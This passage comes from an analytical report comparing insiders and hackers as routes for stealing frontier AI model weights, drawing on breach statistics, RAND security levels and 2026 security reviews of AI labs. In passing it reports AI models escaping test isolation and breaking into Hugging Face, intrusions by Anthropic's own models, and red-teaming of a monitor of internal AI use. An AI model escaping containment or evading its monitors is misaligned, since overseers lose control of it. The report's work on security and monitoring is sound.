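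None of these figures is the chance that a victim will notice an intruder, because they omit intrusions that nobody discovered. Let *a* be the chance that a victim notices an intrusion unaided, and *b* the chance that someone else alerts a victim who has not noticed. Among discovered intrusions, the share that victims found themselves is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*)

If third parties always alert victims who have missed an intrusion, Mandiant's 52% self-detection rate means that victims notice 52% of all intrusions. If third parties alert only one in ten of those victims, the same rate means that victims notice about 10% of intrusions and that about 81% stay undiscovered. The calculation assumes that victims are equally likely to hire Mandiant however they learn of an attack. Companies that catch an intruder early may respond without hiring Mandiant, and the true self-detection rate would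 then be higher.

Outside warnings probably make hacks more visible than insider thefts. An investigator who seizes a hacker's server may find files from dozens of companies and can call each of them, but an engineer who copies files to a drive at home leaves no such server. Warnings can also come late. A report reposted on longform.social gives Mandiant's median time from intrusion to detection as 25 days when a third party alerted the victim and nine when the victim found the intrusion.

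In Mandiant's one comparison between hackers and a kind of insider, the median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false names. Like the BRICKSTORM average, these figures cover only discovered cases. Verizon estimates that the workers have used about 15,000 stolen identities, with each worker using three to five at a time, which implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers. Verizon calls the estimate very uncertain. Most of the known cases seem to have been about wages rather than theft.

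### Spies who can be named

Court cases require a suspect, and a count of suspects can differ greatly from a count of thefts. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, compiled a database of people identified as having committed espionage or related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019, which is broader than a list of economic-espionage prosecutions. The 84 Iranians in it made up 5.7% of the total, which implies about 1,470 people.

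The government was the victim in 83.3% of instances, so companies were the victims in at most about a sixth. Violations of the Arms Export Control Act, which restricts sales of military equipment abroad, made up about two thirds of the offences against the government, or roughly 55% of all instances. Someone can break that law by buying a restricted part and shipping it overseas, without hacking a company or working for one, so the figures don't divide neatly into insiders and hackers. The database also omits hackers whom nobody can name, and prosecutors' priorities influence which other hackers it includes.

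Investigators look into many more cases than become public. In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that the bureau had over 2,000 investigations focused on Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), he added that it opened a new case about every 12 hours, or about 730 a year. The CSIS list averages fewer than ten cases a year. With a gap this large, the public cases could be very unrepresentative, although the gap doesn't measure the number of hidden thefts, because some investigations find nothing and others concern failed attempts.

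CSIS compiles its list from public reports rather than court records, so a hack can appear without a named suspect. The list contains 224 instances of Chinese espionage against the United States, covering 2000 to 2023 according to the Eastern Europe Studies Centre. Among the cases in which CSIS could identify the actor and the intent, 49% directly involved Chinese military or government employees, 41% involved private Chinese citizens, and 10% involved people of other nationalities, usually Americans recruited by Chinese officials. CSIS has no category for insiders, so a private citizen might be an engineer at the victim company or a hacker in Shanghai.

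CSIS also leaves out more than 1,200 lawsuits in which US companies accused Chinese entities of stealing intellectual property. If all of these were separate cases and none involved hacking, adding 1,200 of them would reduce hacking's share from 46% to about 7%. The real effect would be smaller, since some of the lawsuits probably concern hacks or thefts already on the list, but excluding them clearly affects hacking's share.

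Other counting rules make hacking look less common. CSIS counts Operation Aurora once, although it involved more than 30 intrusions, and has a single entry for a Chinese military unit that hacked 115 American victims. Two other entries cover attacks on 72 and at least 48 organisations. If no victims overlap, these four entries cover at least 266 victims, which is more than the number of instances on the whole list. Counting victims instead of instances would make hacking look much more common.

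The list also appears to count one hacking campaign twice. Entries for June 2012 and February 2013 both describe attacks on 23 gas pipeline companies between December 2011 and June 2012. The dates can also mislead. Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, appears under February 2008, when prosecutors charged him, although they determined that he had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979. CSIS warns that a rise in reported cases could reflect more spying or only more reporting, partly because the US government became more willing to blame China publicly.

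### The four counts together

| Source | Who supplies the cases | Period and size | Meaning of "internal" | Main figure | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Nearly 100 contributors, its own investigators and public reports | November 2024 to October 2025; 22,625 breaches | Employees, contractors and other current staff | 12% internal; about 4% without errors | Unnoticed thefts, and many classified ones |
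| Mandiant | Organisations that hire it | 2025; number of cases not given | The victim's own organisation found the intrusion | 48% of victims learned from someone else | Victims who never noticed or didn't hire Mandiant |
| Cato Institute | Identified spies | 1990 to 2019; about 1,470 people | No equivalent; groups people by origin | Government was the victim in 83.3% of instances | Spies and hackers whom nobody has identified |
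| CSIS | Public reports | 2000 to 2023; 224 instances | No insider category | 46% involved hacking | Secret cases; it also excludes lawsuits and smuggling |

Averaging these figures would not produce a better estimate, because they measure different things. Only Verizon gives an insider share, which is 12%. Averaging it with the 54% of CSIS cases that did not involve hacking gives 33%, but this counts all of those CSIS cases as insider cases. CSIS's other methods include buying property next to a research facility, which doesn't require an insider. Weighting the two figures by number of cases gives about 12%, with all of Verizon's biases, because Verizon has a hundred times as many cases.

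Verizon combines many sources in the hope that their biases will "iron themselves out". That works if some sources overstate hacking about as much as others overstate insider theft. It can't correct a bias they all share, and all four sources miss thefts that nobody discovered. If theft by insiders is harder to detect than theft by hackers, or the reverse, adding more lists of discovered cases will not reveal it.

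### From ordinary breaches to model weights

Most of these cases have little in common with the theft of one closely guarded file. Ransomware played a part in 48% of the breaches Verizon analyzed, and where Verizon knew the victim's size, about 96% of ransomware victims were small or medium-sized businesses. The attackers often look for any company with a stolen password or an unpatched machine, while someone who wants a particular AI model can't switch to an easier victim.

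The data stolen in these breaches also differ from model weights. Verizon's most common category was internal material such as emails, plans and reports, which was stolen in 67% of breaches. Passwords and other credentials appeared in 28% and personal details in 23%. Almost anyone in an ordinary office can read some of this material, and one mistaken click can send a customer list to a stranger. An employee is unlikely to email several terabytes of weights to the wrong address, but an engineer could still expose them by mistakenly leaving a storage system open to the internet.

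A leading AI developer should also be much better at stopping common attacks than the average victim. In 1,000 breaches with the same mix as Verizon's, outsiders would cause about 880 and deliberate misuse by insiders about 34. If a developer faced the same attacks but stopped 99% of the outsiders and half of the insiders, about 9 outsider breaches and 17 insider breaches would remain. If it stopped only 90% of the outsiders, 88 outsider breaches would remain. With half of the insiders stopped, insiders would cause more breaches than outsiders only if the developer stopped more than about 98% of outsiders.

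The mix of attackers would also be different at an AI developer. It attracts more state hackers than a typical company, which would raise the number of outside thefts, but it may let only a small share of its staff read the weights, which would lower the number of insider thefts. Neither general breach data nor CERT's surveys of employers can be used to estimate the size of these effects.

### Whether agreement would count for more

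Biased statistics could still be persuasive if they agreed. Suppose a source shows a hacker majority 90% of the time when hackers really do commit most thefts, and 60% of the time when they don't. For a reader who starts at 50%, one source showing a hacker majority raises the probability that hackers commit most thefts to 60%. Four such sources with independent errors raise it to about 84%. If the four repeated the same cases, the probability would stay at 60%.

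The four counts don't agree in that way. Mandiant's executive edition and the Cato figures don't compare insiders with hackers, which leaves Verizon and CSIS. Outsiders account for a large majority in Verizon's count, while hacking accounts for slightly under half of CSIS's cases. Counting victims might bring CSIS's result into line with Verizon's, but including the lawsuits would probably widen the gap.

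The sources also aren't fully independent. Verizon and CSIS both use publicly disclosed incidents, and a prosecution like Chung's can appear in both the CSIS list and a database of identified spies. The sources do support the weaker conclusion that hackers and insiders have both stolen valuable secrets many times. That is a good reason for an AI developer to guard against both, but it doesn't show which is more likely to take its weights.

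## The 2026 security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

Incident statistics include only the thefts that someone noticed, whereas a review of a company's defences can find weaknesses that no thief has used yet. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. At that level, neither could reliably keep out hackers working for a state such as China. The reviews don't show whether a thief would more likely be a hacker or an employee, partly because RAND's third level covers both.

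### RAND's five security levels

RAND based its security scale on five classes of attack, sorted by the people, time and money behind them. Each level matches one class, so a company is at level 3, for example, if it can probably stop attacks of the third class.

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Rough upper limit of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
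| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Level 3 insiders include disgruntled employees and people spying for a rival company. An engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service belongs at level 4 or 5, where the attackers include specialists in recruiting people. A company at level 3 should therefore be able to stop an engineer who steals to start a business, but perhaps not one with a spy agency's help.

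"Probably" also allows for some failures. If a company stops 90% of serious attempts and faces 20 a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, assuming the attempts are independent.

RAND grouped its 38 attack methods into nine categories, such as stolen credentials, supply-chain attacks and physical break-ins, then scored how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker. Only one category, human intelligence, is mainly about recruiting or coercing people. That reflects how RAND sorted the methods and is not evidence that most thefts are hacks.

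Both the scores and the decision to include methods with no public example depend heavily on expert opinion. Readers can't check cases that only the experts know about.

The group of experts is also small. In its acknowledgements, RAND thanks Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, for contributing to the ideas in the report. Neuberger was also one of the two former officials the Financial Times quoted in December, so her criticism of the labs is not fully independent of the scale that reviewers used to rate them.

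### What the reviews reportedly found

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters said it could not independently verify the Financial Times report. The press accounts do not describe the weaknesses behind the ratings.

Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, has studied both companies' security practices. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", meaning level 3. Mehta reports that she wanted them to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Limiting employees' access would protect against insiders as well as hackers who steal an employee's password. All three measures could slow the companies' research. Neuberger saw a mismatch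 between how dangerous the labs say their models are and how much they spend to protect them.

The coverage mostly left out insiders. Faisal describes level 3 as enough to keep out cybercrime syndicates and other groups without state backing, and ynet describes it as enough to stop routine cyberattacks. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article that also puts the leading labs at roughly level 3, does say that the level is meant to stop insider threats. A company just below level 3 may therefore be vulnerable to its own staff, even if the headlines mention only state hackers.

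A single rating also cannot show whether a company is weaker against insiders or outsiders. Suppose one company can stop criminal gangs but not its own engineers, and another can stop its engineers but not the gangs. Both would fall short of level 3, and someone who saw only the ratings could not tell which company should worry more about insiders.

Anthropic disputed how the reviews had been described. It said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Faisal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the standards, so it is not entirely clear who did the reviews.

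The objection is reasonable, but better access might not have raised Anthropic's rating. Outside reviewers can miss a good control that the company keeps secret, but they can also credit one that doesn't work in practice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog post about the company's report of that name, describes how a staff member of METR, the independent evaluator, was given access and spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI. They found several new vulnerabilities. At OpenAI, models that were supposed to stay isolated during tests escaped and broke into Hugging Face. A reviewer who had only read about OpenAI's isolation measures might have judged them adequate.

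Earlier ratings were slightly lower. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put most labs at level 2 or 3, and Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in 2025. Security may have improved since then, but the raters and their methods differed, so the ratings don't establish a trend. The Washington Times reported in 2024 that Gladstone AI, which had met people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, considered some labs' protection against espionage very poor.

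### The attackers Anthropic excludes

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report supports part of the reviewers' case. According to the blog post, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard again did not cover two groups of attackers: sophisticated insiders, defined by their access to the systems that process weights, and state hackers who combine several new zero-days. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer, itself included, could yet stop them.

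ASL-3 and RAND's level 3 sound alike, but they cover different thieves.

| Thief | RAND level 3 | Anthropic's ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal hacking gang | Covered | Mostly covered |
| Dishonest employee with no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Dishonest employee with access to those systems | Covered | Excluded |
| Employee recruited by a foreign state | Not covered | Excluded if the employee has that access or a state programme is targeting Anthropic |
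| State hackers with new zero-days | Not covered | Excluded |

A company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's level 3 because it had not protected its weights against the employees who work with them. That would fit Rosen's remark that Anthropic is not fully at level 3. If that explains the rating, the shortfall that produced headlines about Chinese hackers is partly an insider problem. This is only a guess, because the reviewers' reasons are not public.

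A company can also change its exclusions when the danger hasn't changed. Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It then broadened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic's goal for the whole industry is more demanding than its current standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), as quoted by Zvi, recommends that developers prevent weight theft from significantly raising the risk of a catastrophe, "even if malicious insiders have high levels of access". These insiders include the people ASL-3 leaves out.

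The August report lists ten controls that protect the weights, but Anthropic withheld caveats about six of them and did not say which six. A limit on outgoing data slows any thief, but requiring a second person to approve access is especially useful against a lone employee, and a hardware security key is especially useful against a hacker with a stolen password. Without the caveats, outsiders can't tell whether the weaker controls are those that stop employees or those that stop hackers.

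Anthropic has good reason to keep such details from thieves, but secrecy protects it better against hackers than against insiders. Anthropic (2026) also redacts parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, partly to avoid helping attackers. It shares the full version with every full-time employee, so a dishonest employee already has the information that hackers lack.

The roadmap also shows how difficult Rosen's first proposal would be. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but had not focused on physical security to match. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but says it can't promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Level 5 is further off, and the Effective Altruism Forum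 post estimates it could take five years of research and development.

OpenAI wants governments to require developers to secure their systems, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for public institutions that can support independent assessments. Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale to set security targets. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended level 2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties with a biological or chemical weapon, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These targets were for models with particular abilities, so they don't show how well Google guards the weights it has now.

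### From a rating to a probability

A review of defences helps to estimate *s*, the share of attempts that would succeed. The number of thefts also depends on how many attempts attackers make and which route they choose.

Suppose a state's hacking operations against a developer would succeed 60% of the time, and its attempts to steal weights through a recruited employee would succeed 40% of the time. The state carries out ten operations in all.

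| The state's choice | Expected thefts by hackers | Expected thefts by insiders |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 hacking operations, 2 through employees | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 of each | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 hacking operations, 8 through employees | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The developer's defences are the same in every row, so a reviewer would give the developer the same rating each time. Hackers steal weights more often than insiders only if the state uses hacking for more than four of its ten operations.

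Separate security ratings for insiders and hackers could help predict which an attacker would use, since an attacker might be expected to choose the easier route. A single security level does not separate the two. Attackers also care about more than the chance of success. An engineer who refuses a bribe may report the spy who offered it, while a hacker who fails can often deny involvement and try again. But an engineer who accepts can explain how to run the stolen model. An agency may also use the people it already has, as the KGB did with its recruits and i-Soon with its hackers.

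There is some evidence that states are targeting AI labs. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. The head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence about state-backed espionage, said that spies target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Such hiring suggests the labs take espionage seriously, but it doesn't show how many attempts there have been or of what kind. Rosen argued that the labs would benefit from seeing governments' classified threat assessments, which could contain evidence about attempts that outside reviewers never see.

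The number of attempts is also likely to change, so an estimate based on attempts in 2026 could soon be out of date. Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, because rivals will have fewer other ways to copy its models. It also expects the number of places to attack to grow as it adds computers from more providers, some with weaker security than others.

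Tests by friendly attackers can provide better estimates of *s* than a reviewer's opinion. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security company, had broken into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. This is direct evidence that a small team could reach some of OpenAI's systems, though not necessarily its weights. But one success is weak evidence of the success rate unless we know how many attempts failed, and researchers are much less likely to announce failed attempts than successful ones.

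An equivalent test for insiders would not measure the most important unknown, which is how many engineers are dishonest or would accept a bribe. A company can give a tester an engineer's account and see how much data the tester can copy before anyone notices. In 2024 Anthropic planned to have testers simulate insider threats. Such an exercise measures only what a dishonest engineer could do. The willingness of state hackers is less uncertain because breaking in is their job.

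Detection affects both how many thefts occur and how many become known, since it can stop a theft in progress or reveal one afterwards. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI models to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees, outside attackers and other AI models. If this works, Anthropic could discover more insider cases even as fewer insiders succeed, and someone counting the cases might wrongly conclude that its staff had become less trustworthy.

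Anthropic's 2024 plans also included fake model weights as bait. An employee or a hacker who opened a fake file would set off the same alarm, which could make the numbers of detected insiders and hackers easier to compare, although an employee is more likely to know which files are fake.

### What experts can add

Experts may know about attempts that never became public. Neuberger, for example, led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, which gave her access to secret information about foreign hackers. But experts' experience is selective too. Someone who investigates network intrusions mostly sees hacks, while a counterintelligence officer sees more recruited employees. A panel made up mainly of network specialists could overestimate hacking for the same reason as someone relying on a database of network intrusions.

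None of the expert studies described earlier provides a usable comparison of the two routes. RAND's 2024 interviews came closest, but the experts disagreed most about how often attackers use each route.

Averaging their answers could hide that disagreement. If five experts think hackers would commit 90% of thefts and five think hackers would commit 10%, the average is 50%. Readers could take this to mean that the experts expect insiders and hackers to commit equal shares, although none of the ten does. To show the disagreement, a survey would need to publish the individual answers, or at least their spread.

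It would also be hard to know which experts to trust. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, so anyone can check the forecaster's record. An expert who predicts that insiders will commit 60% of weight thefts may never find out whether that was right, because some thefts may never come to light.

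## What a sound inference about the main theft route would need

The cases so far became public in very different ways, and often the victim had little say in the matter.

| Case | What revealed it | Time until the public knew | Who controlled disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGB technology thefts | Files from a KGB officer | Years | French and American governments |
| Operation Aurora at Google, 2009 | Google's monitoring | About a month after detection | Google |
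| NovelAI, 2022 | Files posted online | Probably days | Whoever posted them |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Files posted on 4chan | About a week after release | The leaker |
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Two anonymous sources | About 15 months | OpenAI, until the sources talked |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–23 | News of his pitch to investors, then Google's logs | 655 days after the first upload | Google, then prosecutors |
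| Miqu, 2024 | File posted on 4chan | Not public | The leaker |
| i-Soon's hacking, 2016–23 | The company's own leaked files | Up to about eight years | An unidentified leaker |
| F5, 2025 | Not public | 67 days after F5 learned of it | F5 and the Justice Department |
| BRICKSTORM, 2025 | Google's security consultants | 393 days on average before detection | The victims, who remain unnamed |
| Suno, 2025 | The intruder | About eight months | Suno, until the intruder talked |
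| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | A member of the group using it | Two weeks | The group member |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Its own monitoring | Five days after the first entry | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's test intrusions, 2026 | Anthropic's transcripts | About three months for the earliest in the July account | Anthropic |
| Recording device at OpenAI, 2026 | A search for surveillance equipment | 13 days after OpenAI found it | OpenAI and the FBI |

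In ten of the 15 rows, someone other than the victim exposed the case. In the other five, the victim either made the case public or reported it to the police, who made it public. A theft would be missing from the table if the thief kept quiet, the victim noticed nothing and nobody else talked. The table therefore doesn't show how likely thefts are to become known, which is needed to correct a count of known thefts, but statisticians have several methods for working with incomplete counts.

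### Bounds on the true ratio

The observed ratio of hacks to insider thefts equals the true ratio multiplied by p / q, where p is the probability that a hack is observed and q is the same probability for an insider theft. An analyst who doesn't know p and q could guess them, or follow the economist Charles Manski's recommendation to report every answer that fits the data and the assumptions one can defend, even if the resulting range is wide.

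Suppose that each probability lies somewhere between 5% and 50%, and that the public knows of equal numbers of hacks and insider thefts. If hacks have a 5% chance of becoming public and insider thefts 50%, there were ten hacks for every insider theft. If the probabilities are the other way round, there were ten insider thefts for every hack. Tighter assumptions shrink the range:

| Assumed range for both probabilities | True ratios of hacks to insider thefts that fit a 1:1 record |
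|---|---:|
| 5% to 50% | 1:10 to 10:1 |
| 10% to 40% | 1:4 to 4:1 |
| 20% to 30% | 1:1.5 to 1.5:1 |

Even the narrowest range leaves open which route is more common. If the public record contains equal numbers of insider thefts and hacks, an analyst trying to rank the routes needs to know which kind of theft is more likely to become public, more than how likely either is to do so. If evidence showed that insider thefts were between one and three times as likely as hacks to become public, equal numbers in the record would mean that hackers had committed between one and three times as many thefts as insiders.

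These figures assume that the public record matches the long-run average exactly. With only five known cases of each kind, an even split is consistent with a long-run split among public cases of anywhere from about 1:4.3 to 4.3:1 (a 95% confidence interval). Combining that with the 5%-to-50% assumption widens the range of true ratios to about 1:43 to 43:1.

A record can still support a ranking if it is lopsided enough. Excluding those caused by error, insiders account for about 4% of the breaches in Verizon's data, so outsiders lead by 24 to 1. If outsiders' breaches were ten times as likely as insiders' to be included in the data, outsiders would still lead by 2.4 to 1. It is therefore fairly safe to say that outsiders are responsible for more of the deliberate breaches of the ordinary kind. The ranking is less secure for breaches in which the stolen data included secrets, which most resemble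 weight theft. Insiders account for about 10% of these, and the same correction would put them slightly ahead.

### What zero confirmed thefts can rule out

The public record contains no thefts of leading developers' weights, so there is no ratio of insider to hacker thefts to correct, but the record can still limit estimates of how many thefts there were. If thefts are rare and independent of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of public thefts. That chance is about 5% at λ = 3 and lower at higher values, so an analyst can take 3 as a 95% upper limit on λ.

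Dividing 3 by the observation probability gives an upper limit on the expected number of thefts, including hidden ones:

| Chance that a theft becomes public | Upper limit on thefts |
|---|---:|
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 5% | 60 |

The calculation works for each route separately. If insider thefts have a 50% chance of becoming public and hacks have a 10% chance, the upper limits are 6 insider thefts and 30 hacks. These limits don't show the ratio of hacks to insider thefts, since the true numbers could be five insider thefts and two hacks, or none of either. The limit for hacks is higher only because hacks are less likely to become public, which makes the absence of public cases weaker evidence that few have happened.

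The limits also depend on what counts as a theft. Counting NovelAI's model as one confirmed hack raises the 95% upper limit on public hacks from 3 to about 4.7. If each hack has a 10% chance of becoming public, the limit on all hacks rises from 30 to 47.

Thefts may not be independent either, since one campaign like Aurora can hit many companies. If a typical campaign took weights from three companies, and either all of its thefts became public or none did, the limit would apply to campaigns rather than individual thefts. With a 10% chance of each campaign becoming public, an empty public record would be consistent with up to 30 campaigns, or 90 thefts.

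### Recent thefts are missing

Some thefts are missing from the public record only because nobody has found or disclosed them yet. Ding's first uploads took 655 days to become public, and OpenAI's 2023 breach took about 15 months. A theft from the summer of 2026 might not become public until 2028.

If thefts by one route take longer to become public, that route can look less common than it is, even if both routes are equally likely to become public eventually. Suppose hackers and insiders each commit one theft a month that eventually becomes public, hacks after exactly 18 months and insider thefts after exactly 6. Two years after the thefts begin, the public knows of 6 hacks and 18 insider thefts. After ten years, it knows of 102 hacks and 114 insider thefts, so the two routes look almost equally common.

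Waiting for more thefts to become public doesn't help if thefts keep increasing, because most of them will always be recent. Continued growth is plausible for AI models, since they are worth far more than they were a few years ago. If hacks and insider thefts were equally common and both doubled every year, and hacks became public after 1.5 years and insider thefts after six months, the public would at any time know of about 35% of the hacks (2^−1.5) and 71% of the insider thefts (2^−0.5). Insiders would then appear to commit twice as many thefts as hackers for as long as the growth continued.

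Epidemiologists use past reporting delays to estimate how many recent infections are missing from the official count. To make a similar estimate for weight theft, an analyst would need the reporting delays for many thefts by each route, and the public has no confirmed cases from which to measure them.

### Estimating hidden thefts from overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then making a second catch. If few of the fish in the second catch have marks, there are probably many others in the lake. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate hidden thefts from two separate lists:

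estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of thefts on each list, and m is the number on both. Suppose an intelligence agency knows of 20 thefts, AI companies have recorded 15, and 5 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. Together the lists contain 30 different thefts, so another 30 would be on neither.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a theft's chance of being on the other. If the agency warns companies about thefts it discovers, the overlap will be larger and the estimate too low. The analyst also has to recognise when the same theft appears on both lists, which is hard when companies remove names and dates. Missing two of the five matches would raise the estimate from 60 to 100.

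A more serious problem is that some thefts may have no chance of appearing on either list. If another 40 thefts left no trace, the true total would be 100, but both lists would look the same and the estimate would stay at 60. The ranking of hackers and insiders could also be wrong. Suppose that separate estimates give 60 hacks and 40 insider thefts. If there were also 10 untraceable hacks and 50 untraceable insider thefts, the true totals would be 70 hacks and 90 insider thefts.

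Anthropic's searches for intrusions by its own models show that a bad estimate can be reassuring. The July search found three incidents, and the later one found those three and one more. The capture-recapture formula therefore estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, the number already known, which suggests that none were missed. But the formula assumes that the searches were independent, and they were not. The estimate would still be 4 if there were incidents that neither search could recognise.

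There are no public lists of weight thefts to compare. General lists of security incidents, such as Verizon's and CSIS's, wouldn't be a good substitute because they share some of their sources.

### Why the same evidence can leave two people apart

People who disagree about the main route may also have started from different beliefs. To update a belief with Bayes' rule, one multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two explanations predict the evidence.

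Suppose that either hackers commit two thirds of thefts or insiders do. A network specialist, who knows how capable state hackers are, starts out 80% confident that hackers commit most thefts. A counterintelligence officer, who knows how often intelligence agencies recruit employees, starts at 30%. Both beliefs are reasonable. Then four thefts become public, three by insiders and one by a hacker.

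If both routes are equally visible, each insider case halves the odds in favour of hackers and each hacker case doubles them, so the four cases together divide the odds by four. The specialist's odds then fall from 4:1 to 1:1, and the officer's from 3:7 to 3:28.

The calculation changes if insider thefts are six times as likely to become public as thefts by hackers, as in the illustrative example at the start of this report. Insiders should then make up 75% of public cases if hackers commit most thefts, and about 92% if insiders do. The same evidence, three insider cases in four, therefore makes a hacker majority more likely.

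| | Starting belief that hackers commit most thefts | After four cases, equal visibility | After four cases, insiders six times as visible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network specialist | 80% | 50% | 87% |
| Counterintelligence officer | 30% | 10% | 43% |

They remain at least 40 percentage points apart in both columns. More cases would bring their estimates closer together if they agreed about visibility. After 20 cases in the same proportion, with equal visibility, both would put the chance of a hacker majority below 1%.

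If they disagree about visibility, more cases can widen their disagreement about the main route. Suppose the specialist thinks insider thefts are six times as visible as hacks, and the officer thinks the two are equally visible. After those 20 cases, the specialist would be over 98% sure that hackers commit most thefts, while the officer would put the chance at less than one in a thousand. Both would have calculated correctly from their assumptions, so they need evidence about visibility, which a longer list of thefts can't provide.

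### Whether this argument proves too much

Someone could object that this reasoning would make it impossible to learn anything about secret crimes, since no one can ever rule out a hidden theft. Police chiefs and insurers make decisions from incomplete statistics every day. By this argument, the method is useless if any record can fit any ranking.

But not every record fits every ranking, as Verizon's 24-to-1 lead for outsiders in ordinary breaches shows. The uncertainty is so large for weight theft because the record is empty and nobody has measured how visible each route is. Several kinds of evidence would change the odds:

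- **An attacker's own files covering both routes.** Suppose an agency's archive listed 12 thefts of weights, 10 of them through recruited employees. Using the same two explanations, the specialist's belief in a hacker majority would fall from 80% to under 2%, at least for thefts by that agency. The archive would include thefts that no victim had noticed.
- **Facts about access.** If each person who can read the weights has an independent 0.1% chance of stealing them in a year, cutting their number from 1,000 to 20 reduces the chance of an insider theft from 63% to 2%. A developer could verify such a change without knowing of a single theft.
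- **Separate security ratings.** Unlike the single ratings that Faisal described, separate scores for defences against hackers and against recruited employees would bear directly on the ranking.

A single confirmed theft would be limited evidence about which route is more common. If hacks and insider thefts were equally easy to notice, one confirmed hack would raise the estimated probability that hackers commit most thefts from 50% to 67%. If hacks were far easier to notice, the increase would be smaller.

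### Does continued distillation mean that rivals lack stolen weights?

Another possible clue is that Chinese companies still train their models on answers from American ones. This may mean that they have no stolen weights, because a company that had them could produce as many answers as it liked on its own computers.

In a joint US advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They also said the companies used proxies to get around geographic restrictions and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and they called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

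In one tactic described in the advisory, the companies tried to extract the models' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. American developers often hide this reasoning from customers, but anyone with the weights could run the model and read all of it. A company that works hard to extract the reasoning therefore probably doesn't have the weights.

A company with stolen weights might still distil for several reasons. It might have stolen last year's Claude and want to copy this year's GPT. Running a very large model also takes many scarce chips, whereas an American company generates the answers it sells on its own chips. Suddenly ending its requests might also make the developer suspicious.

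The thief might also be an intelligence agency that doesn't share what it steals. A government can know about distillation and still not give its companies stolen copies of American models, especially if using those copies in a commercial product might expose the theft.

Bayes' rule can show how much seeing a company distil should lower the belief that it has stolen weights. Suppose the initial belief is 10%, and a company without stolen weights would distil 95% of the time. If a company with them would distil 70% of the time, seeing it distil lowers the belief only to 7.6%. If a company with them would distil just 20% of the time, the belief falls to 2.3%. The true rate for a company with stolen weights depends on its chips, its fear of exposure and the age of the stolen model, none of which outsiders know well.

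So continued distillation is modest evidence that these six companies lack the weights of the models they are copying, and weaker evidence that Chinese intelligence agencies lack them. It hardly helps in comparing insiders with hackers, because companies and agencies can both recruit engineers or use hackers. Distillation would count slightly more against insider theft if engineers mostly sold weights to companies, which would presumably use them, while state hackers mostly gave them to agencies, which might keep them secret.

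Distillation also attracts attention because it is easier to see than theft. Each distillation request goes through the servers of the developer or of a business selling access to its models, while a stolen copy running in a Chinese data centre sends the developer no requests.

### The data that would help

The most direct way to measure visibility is to stage thefts. A developer could put a decoy file beside its weights and hire testers to take it, without telling the security team when. Some testers would start outside the company with no access, and others with an engineer's account. The share of tests that the security team noticed would give a detection rate for each route. The developer could also ask investigators how each tester got in and check their answers, to learn how often they mistake one route for the other.

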